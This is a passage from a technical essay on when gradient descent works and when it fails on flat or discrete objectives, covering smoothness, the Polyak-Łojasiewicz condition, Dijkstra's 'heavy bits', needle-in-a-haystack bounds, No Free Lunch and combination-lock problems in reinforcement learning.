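# Gradient Descent and Discrete Search: When an Objective Gives No Slope to Follow

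## What do gradient methods assume, and where do digital systems break the assumption?

Gradient descent is a method for minimising a number through many small adjustments. In machine learning this number, called the *objective* or *loss*, usually measures how badly a model does on its training data. (If the number is a reward, training maximises it instead, and everything below holds with the signs reversed.) Each adjustment changes the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large language model has billions of them. Modern deep learning mainly uses this method and its variants, as Lee and Lee (2026) note in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*.

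The alternative is to search without slopes, by generating a candidate, reading its score, and using the score to decide what to try next. Which approach works better depends on the shape of the objective. Some objectives slope towards their best value from almost everywhere, while others are flat except at one spot. A six-digit door code is an example of the flat kind, because a guess with five correct digits still doesn't open the door.

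The difference matters for AI safety because people want a trained system to meet a safety *specification*, which states precisely what the system must or must not do, usually for every input in some set. A system either meets a specification or does not, but training lowers an average loss in small steps. The trained system also runs on digital hardware and often acts through discrete outputs, such as commands and program text, where a tiny change can reverse the effect. How far small steps can move a system towards meeting a specification is partly a mathematical question, and answering it starts with the conditions under which gradient descent works.

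### A few steps on a quadratic

Take a single parameter x and the loss f(x) = x², which is smallest at x = 0. The slope at x is 2x. Gradient descent subtracts from x the slope times a *step size* η (practitioners say *learning rate*). At x = 10 the slope is 20, so with η = 0.1 the first step takes x down by 2, to 8. There the slope is 16, and x drops to 6.4, then to 5.12. The loss falls from 100 to 64, 41 and 26. Even on so simple a loss, the step size decides the outcome:

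| Step size η | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| 1.1 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.28 |

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. On the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature (here 2), each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Once the step size η exceeds 2/S, that factor is below −1, so each step carries x across the minimum to a point farther from it than before.

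With many parameters, the *gradient* replaces the single slope. It is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, at the current point. Locally, the loss falls fastest in the direction opposite to the gradient, which Weissmann (2026) shows in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Gradient descent is thus a kind of *hill climbing*, the general name for any search that repeatedly moves to a nearby point with a better score, which here means a lower loss. A plain hill climber finds its next point by trying neighbours, whereas gradient descent calculates the direction. For a neural network, that calculation takes only a few times as long as computing the loss once, however many parameters there are, and this is the main reason for wanting a slope.

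### What smoothness guarantees

A slope describes the loss at one point only. A step of any length needs some assurance that the slope will not change abruptly on the way. The usual assumption is *smoothness*: a loss is smooth with constant L if, for any two points x and y,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient at x, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For f(x) = x², L is 2.

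An upper bound known as the descent lemma follows. Walk from x to x + d in a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most Lt‖d‖. Adding up these differences over the whole walk gives

f(x + d) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d + (L/2)‖d‖².

The middle term is the change that the slope at x predicts, and the last term is the most by which the true loss can exceed that prediction. Now let d be a gradient step with η = 1/L, so that d = −∇f(x)/L. The prediction contributes −‖∇f(x)‖²/L, the error term gives back at most half of it, and what remains is

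f(x + d) ≤ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the same inequality as the first line of the classical convergence proof. Each step lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient over 2L. If the loss starts at f₀ and can never go below f⋆, then T steps can lower it by at most f₀ − f⋆ in total. The T squared gradients therefore add up to no more than 2L(f₀ − f⋆), and the smallest of them is at most

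2L(f₀ − f⋆)/T.

For a loss with L = 2 that starts 100 above its minimum, 400 steps guarantee that the squared gradient is 1 or less at some step.

This guarantee holds for any smooth loss that is bounded below, whatever its shape and however many parameters it has, but it ensures only that gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. A point where the gradient is exactly zero is called a *stationary point*, and it may be a minimum, a maximum, a saddle (downhill in some directions, uphill in others) or part of a flat region. Weissmann writes that the iteration gets stuck at any stationary point, and that without further structure we can only hope to converge to such a point.

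If the loss curves downwards in some direction at a saddle point, then under mild conditions, with probability one, gradient descent from a random start does not converge to that saddle, although the theorem does not limit how long descent can stay near it. However, a result that Weissmann presents as the capture theorem shows that once descent comes close enough to an isolated local minimum, it stays nearby and converges to it, even if the loss is much lower elsewhere.

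### What convexity and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition add

Guaranteeing that a point with zero gradient is a global minimum takes a stronger assumption. The classical one is *convexity*, which means that the straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never runs below the graph. Every tangent plane then never rises above the graph, so the slope at one point constrains the loss at every other point, and the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. After k steps of size 1/L, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most L‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(2k), where x₀ is the start and x⋆ a best point. This bound applies to the loss, not to the distance from x⋆. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cites Yurii Nesterov's result that on some smooth convex functions gradient descent approaches the best point arbitrarily slowly.

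Neural networks do not have convex losses, so theorists have looked for the weakest property that still gives fast convergence. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published separately in 1963, requires a positive number μ such that at every point

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ (f(x) − f⋆).

The gradient has to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum. Combined with the guaranteed decrease per step, this means that each step shrinks the gap to the minimum to at most 1 − μ/L of its previous size. Progress can therefore be slow when μ is much smaller than L. For example, a loss with two parameters might have a curvature of 2 in one and 0.02 in the other. A step size of 1/L = 0.5 removes the error in the steep direction in one step. In the shallow direction, each step removes only 1% of the remaining distance, so halving it takes about 69 steps.

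In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) revisit the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which they named ten years earlier. The condition makes every stationary point a global minimum without requiring convexity. For example, the function x² + 3 sin²x, whose graph is a bowl with ripples, satisfies it. Some functions that satisfy the condition have a downhill direction that sometimes points away from the optimum, yet descent still converges at the fast rate. However, the constant μ can be so small that the rate is meaningless in practice, and the three know of no simple way to check the condition. It also cannot hold globally for standard neural-network training losses, which have stationary points that are not global minima. Local versions can hold, and in work the paper reviews, researchers argue that these may help explain why training succeeds.

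### A plain with one pit

Suppose a loss equals 1 everywhere except in a narrow pit around the only acceptable answer, where it falls smoothly to 0. The loss is smooth, so the basic guarantee applies. If the search starts outside the pit, the gradient is zero, which satisfies the bound of 2L(f₀ − f⋆)/T at the first step, and the search never moves. The theorem still holds because it guarantees only that the search will find a point where the loss is nearly flat.

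A narrower pit raises L because the slope has to build up and die away over a shorter distance. For a pit of depth 1 and half-width r, L must be at least 4/r². But L stays finite, and the bound doesn't depend on where the pit is. Finding the pit therefore depends on a lucky starting point, which quickly becomes less likely as the number of parameters grows. A pit one tenth as wide as the search region in each of ten directions fills only one ten-billionth of that region.

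The PL condition rules out this landscape. On the plain, its left side is 0 and its right side is μ, so the condition fails for every positive μ. Anyone who cites a fast convergence theorem for a search of this kind has therefore assumed that the objective has no such plain, and showing this is usually the hard part.

Real training also often works when the conditions of the guarantee fail. Cohen and colleagues tracked the *sharpness* of the loss, its largest curvature in any direction, as a small image model trained with a step size η of 0.01. Sharpness corresponds to S in the quadratic example, and the stability threshold 2/η was 200. Sharpness reached that level by about step 2,900, the parameters began to swing ever more widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. On a quadratic, the parameters would have diverged, but here the sharpness dropped back below the threshold and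 the swings died down. This happened because swings along the sharpest direction reduce the sharpness, through a third-order term that a quadratic approximation leaves out. Similar episodes recurred for the rest of training, while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same behaviour in the pretraining of language models with up to 787 million parameters. They found it in most of their runs, but it disappeared when the step size was small enough or the batches of training examples fell below a critical size. They also found negative curvature in every run, which would make a quadratic model diverge at any step size, yet the real training did not diverge. Lee and Lee tested ten optimisers on an image-classification task, with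 step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to 1. At the smallest step sizes, after rescaling for each optimiser's built-in gain, all ten followed almost the same path, close to an idealised continuous flow downhill. Training on ordinary data can therefore succeed without the combination of smoothness and a cautious step, and that combination does not help on the plain with one pit.

### Missing, negligible and uninformative gradients

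To diagnose why a search stalls, it is therefore more useful to examine the gradient at the points the search visits most than to note that the loss is not smooth.

The gradient may be *missing*. If the thing to choose is discrete, such as the next instruction in a program, there is no point halfway between two options and hence no slope. The gradient is also missing wherever the loss jumps. Weissmann gives the standard example from classification, the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier has a single parameter, a threshold that sorts ten measurements into two groups. When the threshold slides past one of the measurements, the average loss jumps by 0.1, and the gradient does not exist at that point.

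Between two measurements, the same loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and therefore *negligible*, as on the plain. A gradient can also be negligible without being zero, because practitioners estimate it from a random batch of examples. If the slopes from single examples have a standard deviation of 1, an average over B examples has an error of about 1/√B, so detecting a true slope of one millionth takes on the order of a trillion examples. Hardware rounding also limits how small a slope can be detected.

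A gradient can also be large enough to measure but *uninformative*, meaning it would be much the same whatever the right answer was. The classic example is learning a *parity function*, which gives 1 if the number of ones among a chosen set of input bits is odd and 0 if it is even. The task is to learn from examples which bits belong to the set. According to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proved that the gradient of a neural network's loss is essentially independent of which parity function generated the examples. The parameters may keep changing, but the changes don't help identify the right set. The 2017 paper attributes the difficulties it studied to gradients with too little information about the target, a weak signal relative to the noise, bad conditioning, and units whose output is flat. It concludes that such difficulties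 need not come from bad local minima or saddle points.

*Provable limitations of deep learning* also cautions that an uninformative gradient is not proof that learning is impossible, since a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from the gradients on a list of random inputs. A formal impossibility result needs more specific assumptions and much more work.

Missing, negligible and uninformative gradients call for different treatment. Engineers can often work around a missing gradient by replacing the loss with a smooth substitute, and more data or higher precision sometimes fixes a negligible one. None of these measures adds information about the answer when the gradient contains none. An uninformative gradient is also the hardest of the three to notice, because a chart of gradient size during training can look normal.

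### Why kinks matter less

Many neural networks violate the smoothness assumption with very little harm. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs max(0, t), which is zero when t is negative and t when t is positive. At t = 0 the slope jumps from 0 to 1. No constant L can bound how fast the slope changes there, so the descent lemma no longer applies.

Purdue University's *Automatic Differentiation Can Produce Wrong Gradients* gives an example using two formulas for the same function, max(0, t) and max(0, −t) + t. At t = 0, software that differentiates programs automatically computes a slope of 0 for the first formula and 1 for the second. Subtracting the first from the second gives a function that equals zero everywhere, but the software computes its slope at t = 0 as 1.

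Such errors arise only at the kinks, which take up no volume in the space of parameters. Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels proved in 2020 that training with automatically computed slopes still ends up at critical points from almost every start, if the parameters stay bounded and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. A point is "critical" here if zero lies within the range of slopes around it, as at the bottom of |x|, where the slopes on the two sides are −1 and 1. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If the steps don't shrink, the search can fail to reach the minimum. On |x| with a fixed step size of 0.3, a search that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.2 and then alternates between −0.1 and 0.2 forever.

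Unlike a jump in the 0–1 loss, a kink has a useful slope on either side. The 0–1 loss also has a gradient at almost every point, but that gradient is always zero. Knowing that a gradient exists "almost everywhere" therefore does little to assure us that gradient descent will work.

### Heavy bits

So far the parameters have been continuous, and only the loss has caused problems. A digital system may have nothing continuous to begin with. An *analog* device works with quantities that can take any value in a range, while a *digital* device has a finite number of separate states, which engineers write as strings of bits.

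In a talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra emphasized the contrast between continuous and discrete systems. Pressing a pencil a little harder makes the line a little thicker, and a violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays slightly out of tune. To find out whether a hammer suits a range of nails, one can try the smallest and the largest and assume it will work on the rest. On a typewriter, the Q and the W sit next to each other, but no keystroke produces a mixture of the two. Programs, in Dijkstra's view, are like the typewriter on an enormous scale. Changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, and there is no meaningful measure by which small changes have small effects. For example, on the processors in most desktop computers, the short instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ in one bit. If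 that bit is flipped where a program checks a password, the program may reject the correct password and accept any other.

After a private challenge to the claim, Dijkstra (1992) defended it in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*. He assigned a value to each configuration of n bits and assumed that flipping one bit changes the value by at most 1. He also assumed that distances between values obey the triangle inequality, so going directly from one value to another is never longer than going through a third. Any two configurations differ in at most n bits, so their values can be at most n apart. But ordinary binary notation uses the 2ⁿ configurations to store the numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With three bits, the assumptions allow a maximum distance of 3, but the numbers span 7. With 64 bits, the maximum is 64, but the numbers span more than 10¹⁹.

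Flipping some bits must therefore change the value by a large amount. In binary, 011 stands for 3, and flipping its first bit gives 111, which stands for 7. If the value is instead the count of ones, each flip changes it by exactly 1, but counting to a million then takes a million bits, where binary needs 20. Dijkstra grants this, and explains that his "never" holds as long as people refuse to let the number of bits grow exponentially where linear growth will do. A Gray code orders the configurations so that consecutive numbers always differ in a single bit, but flipping one bit can still change the number by a large amount. In the usual three-bit version, 000 stands for 0 and 100 for 7.

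The proof assumes that values spread out like the numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, which the triangle inequality alone does not guarantee. If we measure distance by the number of differing bits, all 2ⁿ configurations have distinct values, every flip is a small change, and no contradiction arises. But that measure is no use for describing program behaviour, because it treats the two jump instructions as neighbours even though swapping one for the other reverses the password check. The argument is a theorem for numbers but closer to an analogy for program behaviour, where everyday experience of one-character bugs is better evidence.

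Dijkstra was concerned with what a machine stores. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, made a related point about its inputs, which is that digital systems compute discontinuous functions of them. A program that branches on whether a reading exceeds 100 may do one thing at 100.0 and something unrelated at 100.1. Success with the smallest and largest inputs is therefore weak evidence about the inputs in between. This is a large part of why such systems cost so much to test.

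### How continuous can software be?

One reply is that engineers can already protect against stray bit flips with an *error-correcting code*, which stores extra bits so that the machine can detect and undo them. The simplest version keeps three copies of every bit and takes a majority vote. This triples the storage, and better codes need less. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra says in passing that redundancy does not essentially change the picture. He gives no argument there, but his later proof supplies one. Suppose a 20-bit number is stored in triplicate, in 60 bits. Getting from the code for 0 to the code for 1,048,575 takes 60 flips, which together change the decoded value by 1,048,575, so at least one of them must change it by more than 17,000. The code moves these large jumps away from the configurations the machine is normally in, but does not eliminate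 them.

Error-correcting codes give enough protection against cosmic rays and worn memory cells, but they do nothing about design errors, since they preserve a wrong program as well as a right one. They also make search harder for a hill climber that flips one bit at a time, because every flip from a valid configuration now leaves the score unchanged and gives the search no slope to follow.

A better reply is that much software is nearly continuous in its inputs. A digital volume control or a filter that averages sensor readings uses enough digits that rounding is barely noticeable, and away from its branches it behaves much like the analog circuit it replaced. The hammer test is therefore partly valid for such software. Digital systems make discontinuity possible, but how much of it occurs depends on the program. Small changes to the program's text can still have large effects. Changing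 one minus sign in the filter to a plus, for example, may make its output grow without limit.

Neural networks are the most important case for training. A network's output scores are a nearly continuous function of its inputs and parameters, even though the computation runs on digital hardware. Flipping a single bit can still change a parameter enormously. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a parameter equal to 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it adds small amounts to the parameters rather than flipping bits directly, and the arithmetic determines which bits change. In effect, training searches a continuous space, even though the parameters are stored as bits.

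A language model's output is discrete. The model writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by computing a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it always picks the token with the highest score, and "keep" has 2.001 while "delete" has 2.000. Lowering the score for "keep" by 0.002 makes the model write "delete" instead. The program that reads the output then receives the opposite command, and the model chooses every later token based on the changed text. An objective that depends on the scores, such as the probability the model gives to a known correct text, still has a gradient, but an objective that depends only on what the text does, such as whether a generated program passes its tests, jumps at some of the points where the text changes and is flat everywhere else.

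## How many tries does a needle in a haystack or a combination lock take?

In *black-box search*, the only way to learn about candidates is to try them and read their scores. We measure its efficiency by the number of tries it takes, which depends on how much we can learn from each score about the remaining candidates. The worst case is the *needle-in-a-haystack problem*, in which one candidate scores 1 and all the others score 0. The number of tries this problem takes has an exact formula with a short proof.

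### Each failure rules out one place

Suppose a needle is equally likely to be in any of N places, and each try shows only whether it is in the place tried. Take a method that makes no random choices and never repeats a try. Its first try is always the same. If that fails, its second try is always the same too, because the method has nothing to go on except one failure, and so on. Until the search ends there is only one possible history, a row of failures. The method therefore amounts to a list of the N places in a predetermined order. The needle is equally likely to be at any position on the list, so the average number of tries, counting the successful one, is

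(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2.

A cleverer method can only change the order in which places are checked, which makes no difference when all are equally likely. Choosing the order at random doesn't help either, because every order takes the same number of tries on average. A searcher who picks a place at random each time, without keeping track of those already tried, needs N tries on average, about twice as many as one who never repeats a place.

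This is an average over positions of the needle. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, explains how Andrew Yao's principle turns such an average into a bound on the worst case. For any random method, some position of the needle takes at least (N + 1)/2 tries on average. Trying the places in random order without repeats achieves this average for every position, so no higher bound is possible. If the candidates are strings of n bits, N is 2ⁿ and the bound is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + ½. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that this bound applies to hill climbers, evolutionary algorithms and every other black-box method. For 64 bits the average is about 9 × 10¹⁸ tries, or 292 years at a billion tries per second.

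Measuring the gradient as well as the score would not help on the plain with one pit. If the pit fills one of N equal cells, a failed try still rules out only one cell.

Finding one place among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of information. A question that splits the remaining places in half yields one bit, so 14 such questions are always enough. But a failed first try rules out only one place, which yields about 0.00014 bits. Doerr gives a general lower bound of roughly log N/log k tries, where N is the number of possibilities and k is the number of possible results of each try. For the needle, k = 2 and the bound is about 13, far below the true average of 5,000.5, because one of the two results is almost certain in advance.

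The average number of tries falls roughly in proportion to the number of needles. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average as (N + 1)/(n + 1) when n of the N places hold needles and every arrangement is equally likely. With 99 needles among 10,000 places, the search takes about 100 tries on average. Even a huge haystack can therefore be searched quickly if a large enough share of its places hold needles.

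### Two locks

A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If it only opens or stays shut, a thief faces a needle problem and needs about 5,000 tries on average. Now suppose the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit. The thief turns the first dial until it clicks, leaves it there and moves on to the next. Each dial takes at most 10 tries and 5.5 on average, so the whole lock takes at most 40 tries and 22 on average. Every extra dial multiplies the work on the silent lock by ten, while on the clicking lock it adds five or six tries:

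| Dials | Silent lock, average tries | Clicking lock, average tries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,000.5 | 22 |
| 6 | 500,000.5 | 33 |
| 10 | about 5 billion | 55 |
| 20 | about 5 × 10¹⁹ | 110 |

The example goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which imagines a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each, giving it as many combinations as the 20-dial lock in the table. Simon estimated that a thief would have to try fifty billion billion settings without clicks and about five hundred with them. He was interested in how people prove theorems, and thought that signs of progress help them in the same way the clicks help the thief.

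The thief can manage with much less information than these clicks give. Suppose the lock shows only how many digits are correct, without showing which. The thief reads the count once, then turns one dial at a time and watches for the count to rise or fall. This is ordinary hill climbing, and it takes at most 37 tries. If a correct dial clicks only when all the dials to its left are also correct, the thief can still work from left to right. The silent lock is hard because three correct digits score the same as none.

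### No Free Lunch

People often cite a famous theorem as proof that no search method is better than any other. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. They compared methods that never try the same candidate twice and that choose each try only from the scores seen so far. Let c(f, m, a) be the performance of method a after m tries on the objective f, by any measure that depends only on the sequence of scores. Then for any two methods a and b, any m and any value k,

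the number of objectives f with c(f, m, a) = k equals the number with c(f, m, b) = k,

where f ranges over all functions from X to Y. Averaged over all objectives, then, every method performs equally well. This includes a method that always moves to the worst neighbour in the hope of finding the best candidate.

Choosing f at random from all possible functions is the same as rolling a fair |Y|-sided die separately to set each candidate's score. The scores seen so far carry no information about the scores of untried candidates, so whichever one a method tries next, its score is a fresh roll.

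The no-free-lunch theorem counts tries, not computing time. It doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which discard many candidates at once by calculating how good a partial solution can become. It also requires finite sets. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorem holds on the real numbers except in a few extreme cases. Wolpert and Macready point out, however, that a digital computer always searches a finite set because its numbers have 32 or 64 bits.

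The most important assumption is that the average covers all objectives, because almost all of them are noise. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to every string of 20 bits. Programs shorter than a million bits can produce fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these, which is less than one part in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶. Any objective that an engineer writes in a few pages of code is in that small fraction. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) calls it a fundamental objection that so many of the functions in the average are "unnatural" and would never arise in real problems.

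Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem. For a set of equally likely objectives, all methods perform equally well on average exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling which candidate gets which score always produces another member of the set. Very few sets have this property. Of the roughly 10⁷⁷ sets of yes-or-no objectives on three bits, only 511 do. A limit on steepness is enough to remove the property, because if neighbouring candidates can never differ in score by the full range, some shuffles produce objectives outside the set. The smoothness assumption behind gradient descent limits steepness in this way.

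The set of needle problems is closed under permutation, because moving the needle produces another needle problem. Igel and Toussaint give a small example of such a set, the four functions on two bits that equal 1 at a single point. Averaged over these four functions, every search method takes 2.5 tries to find that point.

Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that showing real problems to be unevenly distributed doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm. One has to know how the distribution is uneven and choose a method that fits. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) replaced the uniform average with one that favours simple objectives, meaning those with short programs, and halves the weight for every extra bit. Some methods then do better than others, but under weak assumptions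 no computable method does much better than random search.

Needle functions are part of the reason, because they are very simple to state but give a searcher no clue. The description "zero everywhere except at place i" takes about log₂N bits plus a constant. Each needle function therefore has a weight of at least c/N, for some constant c, and all N of them together have a weight of at least c, however large N becomes. So the average search time can't fall below c(N + 1)/2.

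### A lock with fifty steps

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It improves through the rewards it earns in complete attempts, called *episodes* or *rollouts*. In a standard counterpart to the silent lock, the policy makes H choices in a row, each between two actions, and earns a reward of 1 if all H are right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy has one parameter θᵢ for each step and takes the right action at step i with probability σ(θᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ)). This logistic function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. (The learner doesn't know which action is right, so it doesn't know whether to raise or lower its parameter. Measuring θᵢ in the helpful direction just keeps the formula short.) The average reward is the probability of getting every step right:

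J(θ) = σ(θ₁) σ(θ₂) ⋯ σ(θ_H).

A uniformly random policy has every θᵢ at zero and succeeds with probability 2^(−H). The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of J in each parameter is

∂J/∂θᵢ = (1 − σ(θᵢ)) J(θ),

which for the random policy is ½ · 2^(−H) = 2^(−(H+1)). At H = 50 this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

This objective is smooth, and every slope points toward the correct combination everywhere, so there are no false peaks. The signs of the fifty exact slopes would reveal the whole combination at once. But a learner cannot calculate those slopes without already knowing the combination, so it has to estimate them from episodes.

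The classic estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies an episode's reward by the slope of the log-probability of the actions taken. A failed episode has a reward of 0, so its estimate is 0. A successful episode gives an estimate of ½ for every parameter and happens with probability 2^(−H), which gives the correct average of 2^(−(H+1)). Until the first success, every estimate is zero and the policy doesn't change. With H = 50 steps, the first success takes about 10¹⁵ episodes on average, or 36 years at a million episodes per second. A language model trained this way doesn't change either if it never solves any of its training problems.

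With a step size of 1, the first success raises each parameter by ½ and the chance of a right action from 50% to 62%. The average wait for the next success drops to about 20 billion episodes, roughly 57,000 times shorter than the wait for the first, so nearly all of the episodes come before the first success.

Miani, Parton and Romito (2021) explain in *Curious Explorer* that a policy's average reward weights each situation by how often the policy reaches it, so improving behaviour in rarely visited situations barely changes the objective, even if a good policy would depend on them. In the lock, a random policy reaches the last step on the right path once in 2⁴⁹ episodes, and in all the others its last action has no effect on the reward. Theorems showing that policy gradients converge to the best policy usually avoid this problem by assuming that training starts from every situation with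 some reasonable probability. For learners that always start from the same situation, *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) lists the number of samples that standard policy gradients need as exponential in the length of the task.

### A learner that can see where it is

So far the learner has seen only the final reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a version in which the lock is a chain of states. The right action leads to the next state and the wrong one to a dead end. The learner sees which state it is in, so it can tell whether each action was right, as if the lock clicked. Many learners ignore this information. For example, *ε-greedy* exploration takes the action that looks best so far and occasionally a random one. Before the first reward, no action looks better than another, so ε-greedy needs on the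 order of 2^H episodes, as blind guessing does.

A more systematic learner keeps a table of the actions it has tried in each state and acts as if every untried action led to the reward. Researchers call this principle *optimism*. If an action leads to the dead end, then in the next episode the learner repeats the actions that worked up to that state and takes the other action there. Each failed episode reveals one wrong action, and a lock with H steps has only H of them. With 50 steps, the learner opens the lock in at most 51 episodes and in 26 on average, instead of 10¹⁵.

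When actions have uncertain results, trying each one once is not enough. Optimistic methods therefore add a bonus to each action's estimated value and shrink the bonus as data accumulate. Foster and Rakhlin show that for suitable versions of these methods, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

The same idea can make policy gradients work where they would otherwise fail. Agarwal and colleagues' method keeps a collection of earlier policies that together reach many states, and starts policy-gradient training from those states. Curious Explorer gives an artificial reward for visiting rarely visited states, then uses the resulting policies to choose starting points for ordinary training. Miani and colleagues found that it improved two standard policy-gradient methods on a combination lock designed to be difficult. Both approaches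 still follow gradients, but they start where the gradients are large enough to measure.

### Hidden states and restarts

The table of tried actions works only if the learner recognises a state when it comes up again. If the learner sees a camera image at every step and no image ever appears twice, each image looks like a new state and the table is useless. The learner can still succeed in polynomially many episodes, according to work that Agarwal and colleagues review, if there are only a few hidden states behind the images and it starts with a manageable set of candidate models that includes a correct one. The lock becomes hard again when there are so many possible ways to decode the images that finding the right one takes exponentially many episodes.

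On a plain lock, a learner that can begin an episode at any step can learn the last action first, because a mistake there immediately loses the reward. It can then learn the second-to-last action, and so on back to the start. This often works even with unrecognisable images, because the learner can compare the average rewards of the two actions.

Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, proved, with results obtained via the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro, that restarts do not always help. The learner may start episodes at any step, from a random state supplied by a *reset distribution*. This distribution covers the states well, in that no policy reaches any state more than four times as often as the resets do. The learner also has a list of 2^H candidate policies, each a fixed sequence of actions, and knows that the best policy is on it. Even so, for one family of problems,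 finding a policy within ⅛ of the best average reward takes a number of episodes exponential in H.

The construction hides the clicks by making them cancel out. Behind the images, each step has four hidden states, G, B, V and N, and episodes normally begin in G. In the first half, a wrong action moves the learner from G to B or from V to N. In the second half, a wrong action moves it from V to B, and in the other states actions have no effect. The final reward is 1 in V, ½ in G or N, and 0 in B. Resets in the first half, after the opening step, land in each of the four states equally often. The final rewards are then:

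| Hidden state at the reset | All later actions right | A mistake in the first half | Mistakes only in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| N | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Both columns with mistakes contain two rewards of ½ and two of 0. Since the learner can't tell the rows apart, it sees the two rewards equally often whether it made one mistake or forty. The pattern changes only when the learner gets a whole sequence of at least H/2 actions right. Resets in the second half land only in G or B, where actions don't matter, and a normal start gives a reward only if the first H/2 actions are all right. For H = 100, the learner therefore has to guess at least 50 actions in a row correctly to get a useful reward.

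The result covers only learners that make no random choices of their own and must return a policy from the list. It assumes images so varied that they effectively never repeat and reveal nothing about the right actions. It is also a worst case that engineers are unlikely to meet by accident. With good resets, older algorithms learn from polynomially many episodes if the list satisfies a stricter condition, roughly that improving any policy on it step by step always gives another policy on the list. Li's result means that merely including the best policy on the list cannot replace this condition.

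Better resets reduce the number of episodes needed, but not to a polynomial. Suppose that no action in any state makes a next state more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under the resets. Li shows that the number of episodes is then exponential in √H instead of H. The algorithm works backwards in blocks of √H steps. Guessing a whole block at random takes a number of tries exponential in the block's length, but errors multiply only at the boundaries between blocks, and there are only about √H of those. A matching lower bound shows that no learner covered by the theorem can do fundamentally better.

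### Opening the box

These counts all apply to a searcher who can only try candidates and observe the results. A locksmith who takes the cover off a bicycle lock can read the combination from the mechanism without any tries. Similarly, if a program compares its input with a stored 64-bit password, guessing the password takes 9 × 10¹⁸ tries on average, but anyone who can read the program's memory can find the password there.

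A problem that takes few tries can still be hard. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group in a network whose members are all directly connected to one another. A black-box searcher can test each pair separately, compute the answer from the results, and confirm it with one more try. For a network of 100 members, this takes at most 4,951 tries. But the computation, which isn't included in that count, may take exponential time because the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for a vast range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

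The needle bound therefore doesn't show that finding a logical formula's only solution is hard for an algorithm that can read the formula. Suppose a formula has 50 yes-or-no variables and a single solution. An algorithm that only tests assignments is searching for a needle in a haystack, but one that reads the clauses can use a single short clause to rule out a quarter of all assignments before its first try.

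## How can a smooth loss say nothing about the answer?

Gradient descent fails on the needle problem because the score is the same almost everywhere. Learning a parity function is hard for a different reason. The gradient is nearly the same vector whichever parity is the right answer, so with a few dozen input bits, ordinary training on a typical parity does no better than guessing. This happens even though every example carries information about the answer, the loss can be smooth, and the gradient is rarely zero.

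### Partly right guesses earn nothing

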